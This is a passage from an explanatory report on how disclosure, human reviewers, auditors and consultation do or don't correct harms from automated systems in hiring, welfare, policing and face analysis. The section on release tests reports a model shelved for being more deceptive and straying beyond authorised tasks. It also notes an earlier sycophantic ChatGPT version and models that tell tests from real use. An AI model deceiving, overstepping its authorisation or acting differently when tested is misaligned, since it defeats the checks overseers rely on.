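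The sample is also narrow, with five companies accounting for 76 percent of the matched incidents. Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the relevant risk, perhaps because one incident hardly matters to companies that large. OpenAI, which doesn't file with the SEC, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Public agencies don't have shareholders, so this kind of disclosure would have done nothing for Dutch parents or Australians on benefits. The researchers also observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't tell whether a company that left out a risk had no costs from it or didn't report them.

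Disclosure in financial filings has reduced harm in at least one industry. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied an American law that required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Injuries at those mines fell compared with mines whose owners weren't registered. The records were already public, so the improvement presumably came from putting them in front of people whose opinion mattered to the owners. The records also covered violations at particular mines, which are much harder to dismiss than a warning that mining can be dangerous.

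### Publishing error rates for face analysis

The best evidence that disclosure leads to correction comes from an audit of software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. The products made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified more than 30 percent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published these figures and named the companies.

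Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates had fallen overall, and by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's product misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent.

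Amazon and Kairos could have read the audit and tested their own products. If information alone led to correction, they should have improved along with their competitors. Being named in the table, where customers and reporters could see it, seems to have mattered more. However, Raji and Buolamwini have only one measurement for each of these two companies, so they can't show how much either had improved since the audit. The three named companies may also have been planning new versions already.

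A later test supports the idea that naming matters. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, Amazon had been through its own public audit, but Clarifai hadn't. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between each product's best and worst groups, which combined gender with lighter or darker skin.

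| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap on gender, the task that auditors had publicly tested, but had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only what the audit measures. The age figures are consistent with this, but age is also a harder task. All three products made many mistakes on it, and a product that makes few mistakes on a task can't have a large gap there. Several gaps were also small on other tasks that nobody had audited.

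Companies may also have trained later commercial products on the parliamentary photographs, which had become well known and easy to get, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). If so, a good score on those photographs shows little about how well the products work on other people. The celebrity results make this less worrying because the improvement carried over to different faces, although celebrities, like parliamentarians, are not typical of the public.

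A more serious limitation is that the first audit tested how well software classified gender, while the wrongful arrests come from face recognition, which looks for a person in a collection of photographs. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites 2019 tests of many face recognition products by the American standards agency NIST, which found false match rates orders of magnitude higher for some groups than for others. The first audit led companies to correct a fault that was embarrassing and easy to measure, but it didn't show whether they would correct the faults that did the most harm. The products tested also date from 2018 and 2019, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current products perform.

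### New York's law on hiring tools

In those audits, researchers chose the products and published the results themselves. New York City tried to make disclosure routine with Local Law 144, which its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

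The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. That just meets the 80 percent standard that federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid such employers and that employers would then choose fairer tools.

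For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audits and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for well over a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

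Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that acknowledges relying on it this heavily would have to publish an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the resulting uncertainty about who is complying.

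Employers also have good reasons not to publish a bad audit. Someone who sues for discrimination could use it as evidence, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer with a good audit has much less to lose by posting it. We should therefore expect published results to look better than unpublished ones. The published results do look good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 percent of the impact ratios in the audits collected for the earlier study were above 0.8.

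Missing data can also make a published result look better. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 180 of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. But another 200 people apply without stating their sex, and the tool advances only 20 of them. If 150 of those 200 are women, and the tool treats the men and women among them alike, the true ratio is 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 in this way.

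An audit can also miss discrimination by averaging results across jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits but still discriminate by race and role. For example, a tool could favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for office jobs. The two effects could cancel out in the total, even though the group is still at a disadvantage when applying for office jobs.

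Enforcement depended on complaints. In June 2025 the head of the department told the city council that her department had received few of them, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for this law from the previous administration (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised an "education-first approach".

Six months later, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department, which may help explain the shortage of complaints. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors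 found at least 17 at the same companies. They called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department accepted most of their recommendations.

The outlook changed in 2026. The department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use because algorithmic decisions are among Levine's priorities. His strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Meanwhile, the federal government has been moving the other way. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes its attack on a rule enforced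 by the agency she used to chair, which says an employer can be liable for a test that unfairly excludes a group even if it didn't mean to. Without that rule, an employer would have less to fear from a bad audit, and perhaps less reason to act on one.

Local Law 144 doesn't refute the opacity view, because so little disclosure took place. Its effect on hiring discrimination is unknown, since nobody knows which employers use the tools or how the tools behaved before the law. It does show that a disclosure requirement can fail to produce disclosure. The city let employers decide whether the law applied to them and left the checking to a department that, by its own account, wasn't equipped to do it.

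### What ended the systems that were cancelled

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies stopped the systems because they found that they didn't work well enough, or after journalists investigated, campaigners protested or people went to court, and usually for more than one of these reasons.

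*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of its harms or possible harms. It describes six phases: somebody discovers the system, works out what is wrong with it and spreads the news; the critics and the organisation argue; the organisation decides; and the system ends. Campaigns may repeat some phases. Disclosure is essential to the first three phases, but it doesn't determine what the organisation decides.

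Both studies cover only systems that were discontinued, so they can't show how often exposure leads to correction. Many systems have stayed in use despite bad publicity. Allegheny County still uses its screening tool after years of criticism. When Britain's welfare department published the lopsided referral rates of its model for benefit advances, it promised only to retrain the model.

The order of events is better evidence of what ended a system than a list of causes is. The table compares some of the cases already described.

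| System | When the fault became public | What changed | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Around the start of 2017 | The government stopped using averaged income alone in November 2019 | It was about to lose in court |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Mostly after the city had paused it | The city paused it in 2021 | Internal checks had found bias it couldn't remove |
| Epic's sepsis model | 2021 | Epic released a new version in 2022, but over 100 organisations still used the old one in 2025 | Poor results in published tests |
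| GPT-4o update | Within days | OpenAI withdrew it within five days | Ridicule from users |
| Face analysis | Early 2018 | All three named companies released new versions within seven months | Bad publicity among customers and in the press |

Companies corrected their products fairly quickly when customers could see the fault and a better version was available. People dealing with the Australian government had no alternative provider, and the government held out until it faced a court ruling. Rotterdam does not fit either pattern well, because the city acted on its own checks before outsiders could see much. Its managers evidently cared about bias, or at least about the consequences if someone else found it.

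Allmendinger and colleagues mention a few other corrections, which they attribute to regulators, courts or the press, and not to anything the companies had told investors. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement. Facebook had been openly suggesting the names of people in users' photographs for years.

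*When AI Fails, What's Next?* warns that a news report of a response to an AI failure doesn't establish that the response was carried out or that it worked. The paper treats denial as itself a harmful response, because it delays the information regulators and courts need before they can act. Switching a system off is easier to verify than most reforms, but it doesn't compensate the people the system has already harmed, as the Dutch parents found.

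### When disclosure has worked

Disclosure has led to correction when it was specific enough to embarrass somebody. The face analysis audit reported a named product's error rate for a named group, alongside a competitor's lower rate. Mine owners had to report their own safety records. A warning that AI "may be inaccurate" doesn't embarrass any particular company, because it applies equally to all of them. The information also has to come from someone who can't choose what to leave out, and New York's law failed to ensure this.

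Someone must also be able to act on what is disclosed. Customers can leave a company, and a claimant can sue an agency if she has the evidence and a lawyer. Neither helps much when the harm is spread thinly over the public, or when the people affected are poor and have no alternative. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore want public authorities to fine companies for harms that would otherwise cost them nothing. The fines would make these harms material to investors, so companies would have to disclose them in their filings, but any correction would then be due mostly to the fines.

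The evidence so far suggests that disclosure is often necessary for correction but rarely sufficient. This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and in nearly all of them the organisation learned about the fault, saw it published and faced some kind of adverse consequence at about the same time.

An experiment could separate the effects of private disclosure, publication and fines. A regulator with the power to demand data could collect it from 120 hiring tools and randomly divide the tools into four groups of 30. It would tell the first group nothing and leave their data unanalysed for a year, so that it wouldn't be withholding evidence of discrimination. It would give the second group their results in private. It would publish the results of the third and fourth groups, and warn the fourth of a fine for any large gap that remained after a year. It would then test all 120 tools again with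 new applicants.

If the second group improved as much as the others, the companies had only needed to know about their errors. The opacity view predicts a large difference between the second group and the third, while the aims view predicts that the fourth group will do much better than the third. The regulator would need to record how many customers the third group lost, since publication can cost a company money even without a fine. It should also measure at least one kind of error that it hadn't told anyone about, to find out whether the companies had fixed their tools or had only raised their scores on the errors it disclosed.

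## Do human reviewers and auditors catch the errors?

Even after someone discloses an error, a person has to correct it. In most governments that use risk scores, a caseworker, judge or police officer makes the final decision, at least on paper, and could do this. Yet in Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part were wrong. Adding a checker should reduce failures if they last because nobody checks the system, so it matters whether oversight is missing or is there and not working.

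It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer is any good, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can overrule a model equally often. Suppose the invented benefits office's model flags 121 claims, 97 from honest people and 24 from people who were overpaid, and an investigator overrules 60 of the flags. This would look like vigorous oversight even if she chose the 60 at random. In that case she would clear about 48 honest people and 12 who had been overpaid, and four fifths of the people still on the list would be honest, the same as before. If she instead phoned employers and cleared 58 honest people and two who had been overpaid, that share would fall to less than two thirds.

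### The case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. Others allow a machine to advise but require that an official be free to disagree. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the system, understands it and weighs other information.

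Green argues that people can't reliably oversee these systems. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the computer suggests. Officials with real discretion often overrule good advice and follow bad advice. Explanations of how a model reached its result can make people trust the result more, even when it is wrong.

Automation bias also persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. It can lead to an error of omission, such as when an investigator overlooks a forged payslip because the model raised no alert. It can also lead to an error of commission, such as when she suspends the hospital cleaner's benefit because of a high score, although the payslip in the file explains the score.

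Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS reoffending scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it needs a better safeguard than a judge's ability to spot its mistakes.

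He would put the main check earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval. This is still oversight, so his argument counts against one kind of reviewer but not against the oversight view as a whole.

Defenders of human review reply that it can work if the job is well designed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn what the AI tended to get wrong, or to focus on borderline cases. An investigator with forty files might similarly do better by looking closely at the ten people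 with irregular wages. But the workshops had only four groups of three and were held to design a better interface, so they don't show that these approaches catch more errors.

### Early experiments with risk scores

Much of the early evidence came from people with no experience of the job. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The researchers already knew the actual outcomes. They also showed risk scores to a randomly chosen part of the group.

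Participants who saw the risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone did. They couldn't tell how accurate it was, and those who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse. The defendant's race also affected how they used the score. When it was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their predictions 25.9 percent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were 36.4 percent more likely to depart from the score towards higher risk when the defendant was black. The model didn't use race, so an audit of the model alone would have missed this.

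A later experiment separated predicting a risk from deciding what to do about it. A judge might think that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing his court date and still release him, because he could lose his job if jailed. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the judge's estimate without changing how the judge weighs that risk against other concerns. Green and Chen (2020) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 people, again recruited online.

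The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but they also changed how people weighed the risk. In decisions about government loans for home improvements, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. In decisions about jail before trial, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. An agency that introduces an accurate score could therefore make its policy harsher without anyone deciding to.

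These participants weren't judges, and a mistake cost them at most a few cents. Real judges sometimes override risk scores. The 2019 paper reports that after Kentucky required courts to consult a risk score in 2011, the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants. The share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back towards its old level.

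### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people closer to the real job. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay.

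About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no apparent difference. People followed both models about equally often, and didn't follow either much. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

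Yet the advice still affected decisions. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. A small push in the same direction, repeated over some 5,700 decisions, was enough to cause the change. So reviewers can ignore most of a machine's advice and still fail to filter out the discriminatory part.

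In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described putting their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving reviewers this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, since people can't easily learn from mistakes they never hear about, but the experiment didn't test it.

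A study of recruiters at work is more encouraging. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023 an AI recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can ignore. The recruiters don't see names, photographs or gender. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The table shows a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances.

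| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if nobody had reviewed it | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from their own later searches | 0.88 |
| Recruiters who used the list: everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

Recruiters seem to have corrected part of the AI's imbalance, and more of it when they looked more closely. Among candidates on the list, the ratio rose from 0.65 for those who appeared on a recruiter's screen to 0.74 for those whose details the recruiter opened and 0.79 for those the recruiter contacted.

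But the recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The AI's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them. The ratio also compares women and men across all the CVs online, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so some of the gap could reflect the kinds of vacancy employers advertised. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

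*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that the results may differ in large part because only some studies tested people doing their own jobs. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four didn't. All four had tested experts on realistic tasks. Most of the nine had used online workers or given experts unfamiliar work, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The review's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is plausible because people paid by the task have little reason to spend time checking a computer's answers.

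The timing of the AI's recommendation may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on the AI more if they saw its recommendation before forming a view, and decided more accurately if they formed their own view first. An office could easily apply this by hiding the score until the investigator has written down her conclusion.

A larger review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the optimists, because the pairs may still have done better than people alone. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, a model 90 percent and the pair 80 percent, the pair does better than the person but worse than the model. The review also found gains where the AI was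 no better than people to begin with. A human check is therefore most promising where reviewers are good at the task without help, but agencies don't usually buy models for tasks their staff already do well.

### Screeners in Allegheny County

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions that Allegheny County's call screeners made about real families at work with what would have happened if the county's child-welfare tool had decided alone. They originally found that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71 percent of black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was only 9 points when screeners made the decisions using the tool.

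The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses and reported the results below in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Gap in original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
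| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |

The main finding still held, and screeners clearly didn't simply follow the tool's recommendations. But the county never based decisions on the tool alone, so the 17.9-point gap is for a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the researchers classed as high-risk. If the county had investigated only the children in the "mandatory" group, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still larger than the screeners'.

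The screeners' achievement looks more modest when compared with the county's earlier practice. The gap was 7.8 points without the tool and 7.1 with it, so the screeners mostly prevented the tool from widening it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a larger improvement of 3.3 points. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that access to a score narrowed racial gaps in investigations, though only among low-risk children. Screeners and scores may each correct some of the other's bias.

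Screeners could also catch obvious mistakes. A glitch in the first version of the tool produced wrong scores, and Green acknowledges that, in one evaluation, staff overrode many of them. He contrasts this with other research in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse.

It is less clear whether the screeners were more accurate than the tool. In the original analysis the tool was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. In the new analysis the screeners did slightly better, at 50.4 percent to the tool's 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also object to the test because it scores screeners on the outcome the tool predicts, which the screeners were not trying to predict.

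### Police officers and face matches

Police are also supposed to check a computer's suggestion before acting on it, but some have done so badly. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

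Other cases have come to light since, including the Maryland arrest recorded in the AI Incident Database. Counting them wouldn't show how often police checks fail, because the count would leave out the wrong matches that officers rejected.

A screener can catch errors that a police officer misses because the screener has the caller's account of what happened, which the tool doesn't use. An officer who compares two photographs has only the information the software used. Because the software searched a large collection for the most similar face, even a wrong match will usually look like the suspect. To catch the error, the officer needs different evidence, such as an alibi or a record of where the person was that day.

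### What the EU asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and policing. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

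Two people must separately confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. Even where it applies, a second officer would catch only some of the first officer's mistakes, because two people comparing the same similar faces will tend to make the same errors.

Under the Act, overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as notice inaccurate results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes their performance hard to judge. For example, if a developer has tested a hiring tool against one definition of fairness, it is unclear whether the employer's overseer must use the same one. Proving automation bias also requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and people may reasonably disagree about that. The paper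 concludes that, for now, a court would have to rely on expert testimony.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which gives employers and agencies more time to prepare. The duties will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce harm. The delay would be a good opportunity to measure how well reviewers perform before the rules take effect.

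### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor can examine thousands of decisions together and find patterns that a reviewer of single files would miss, but needs the right records and someone who can explain them. The Allegheny researchers had real case data and believed they were using the same files as the county's official evaluation. In April 2022, county staff told them they had the wrong files and that the variable they used to identify each child contained errors. With the corrected data, the number of children in the main analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and the comparison of accuracy reversed.

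The county's staff helped correct this mistake within ten days. A less cooperative agency could have refused to explain its data, or waited for publication and then used the mistake to discredit the whole study. An auditor with a legal right to records and to answers from staff would depend much less on an agency's cooperation.

She also needs to run the model, as the journalists in Rotterdam did, and to know how often it is wrong about each group, which the journalists never found out. Finding the people whom a model wrongly overlooked is harder still. If the benefits office investigates only the claims the model flags, it never learns about errors among the rest. To find those errors, the auditor would have to ask the office to check a random sample of unflagged claims as well, which costs money and bothers some honest people.

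Auditors need skill and time as well as access. New York's consumer department could read the published hiring audits but missed nearly all the problems that state auditors found at the same companies. Auditors must also be free to ask whether the model predicts the right thing.

### Tests that can stop a release

Developers also review their own systems before anyone uses them. After the trouble with its overly agreeable version of ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to let such problems block a release. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that in September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the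 model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a product when its findings count. It is weaker evidence that such reviews catch most faults, because outsiders hear about the models that fail review and can't easily tell which others should have failed. A benefits model gives the same score whether or not it is being audited, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

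### When review has worked, and how to test it

The best results came from people who were doing their own jobs, could depart from the machine's advice, and had information or options that the machine lacked. Allegheny's screeners had the details of the call, and Jobindex's recruiters could search for other candidates. The London officers could reject a match but had little information to judge it by. This pattern comes from comparing very different studies, so some other difference between them could explain it.

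The benefits office could test its reviewers. For six months it would keep paying everyone while investigators recorded whom they would have suspended. It would randomly divide the flagged claims into three groups. In the first, the investigator would see the score before reaching a conclusion. In the second, she would write down her own conclusion before seeing the score, and in the third she would never see it. A separate team would then contact employers to establish the truth about every claim.

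The office could then count the honest people each group would have suspended and the wrong claims each would have missed. If investigators who saw the score first would have suspended nearly everyone the model flagged, Green would be right about that office. If those who wrote down their own conclusion first did much better, the problem would be how the office had organised the review, which it could fix quickly.

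A regulator could test auditors in a similar way by planting ten known faults, such as a mislabelled variable or a misleading proxy, in copies of a model and giving the copies to several audit teams. Some teams would get only the paperwork, others could also run the model, and the rest could read the case records and question staff as well. Comparing how many faults each team found would show how much each kind of access helps. The regulator should ask benefit claimants to suggest some of the faults, because its own experts might plant only the kinds that auditors already know to look for.

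## Does consulting affected people change what is deployed?

A regulator that asked benefit claimants where a model might go wrong would give them a small part in overseeing it. People who blame ethical failures on exclusion expect more from participation, because they think an agency that hears from affected people early enough will build a different system, or none. Critics reply that agencies hold the meetings, write up the comments and then deploy what they had already planned.

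The two arguments for participation lead to different predictions about consultation. Asking people should improve a system if agencies mainly lack knowledge, even if officials keep all the power. But if agencies mainly lack a reason to listen, consultation will change little until affected people can refuse.

### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) ranks kinds of participation by how much power they give people over the result. She had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

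| Rungs | Arnstein's name for the group | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Sit through officials' attempts to persuade or "cure" them |
| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | Listen, speak or advise, while officials decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold most of the seats, or run the programme |

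In New Haven, officials seeking a federal grant ran a large public meeting themselves and asked for a show of hands on each part of their plan, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, a question to which almost no one would object.

Consultation sometimes changed a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners agreed to replace the lessons with new credit services.

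Arnstein also noticed that people ask for little when they don't know what they could have. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know about other options, such as free health insurance. If the invented benefits office asked claimants about its letters, they might suggest clearer wording and never learn that the office could have looked for unclaimed benefits instead of fraud.

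She called the ladder a simplification. A real one might have 150 rungs, and neither officials nor poor residents all want the same thing.

### How much say people get in AI projects

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, applied a shorter scale to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. The scale runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. Most of the projects only consulted people.

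All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs or thresholds, and only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Participants could not rule out using AI in any of the projects. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases, and 57 of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values did so only once. One researcher admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing.

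The finding that nobody could rule out AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review accepted only papers that described the design of an AI system. A team that participants had persuaded to drop the idea would probably have had no system to write about.

Findings from later surveys are more mixed, partly because the surveys collected different information. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 projects found their participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and they tended to choose people who would use the system or label its data, a group that would not include someone like a hospital cleaner. One health care project left out patients because its tool was for staff.

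*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) rated 59 studies that explored future technologies through scenarios, using the same scale as Delgado and colleagues. Consultation was again the most common level, with 21 studies, but 17 reached collaboration. Researchers can share power over an imaginary system fairly easily, because no agency has committed to saving money with it.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is an atlas of 131 projects whose public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. It lists 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. These counts seem to reverse the earlier result, but the atlas's entry rule excludes much of the weak consultation that Delgado and colleagues found, and Mushkani warns against treating the counts as estimates of how common each kind is. People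 took part in defining the problem in 85 projects but in developing the model in only nine.

All these surveys measure how much say people had. They don't show whether the finished systems did less harm, so evidence on that comes from a few individual cases.

### Detroit held its hearing after the purchase

In 2017 the Detroit police signed a contract with DataWorks Plus for face recognition software, which they added to Project Green Light, a network of surveillance cameras. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, they did this without public input or the city council's approval. The police department published rules for the software in 2019, and civil rights groups campaigned against the software for years.

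On 29 September 2020, the council heard public testimony and then voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate said that victims of crime wanted the police to have "any and all tools" available.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's objection as a mere preference, to be weighed against the wishes of crime victims. That fairly describes what happened to her argument, but crime victims are affected people too, and many of Detroit's are Black. An elected council that hears both groups and sides with one hasn't necessarily ignored the other. The stronger complaint is that by 2020 the police had been using the software for about three years, so opponents had to persuade the council to take away a tool the police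 already relied on.

The campaign did change the rules for later purchases. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy any new surveillance technology. However, in "exigent circumstances" the police can continue or expand surveillance without the usual approval. The police decide what counts as exigent, and the council considers approval in closed session. Petty predicted that repeated extensions under this exception could cancel out the policy.

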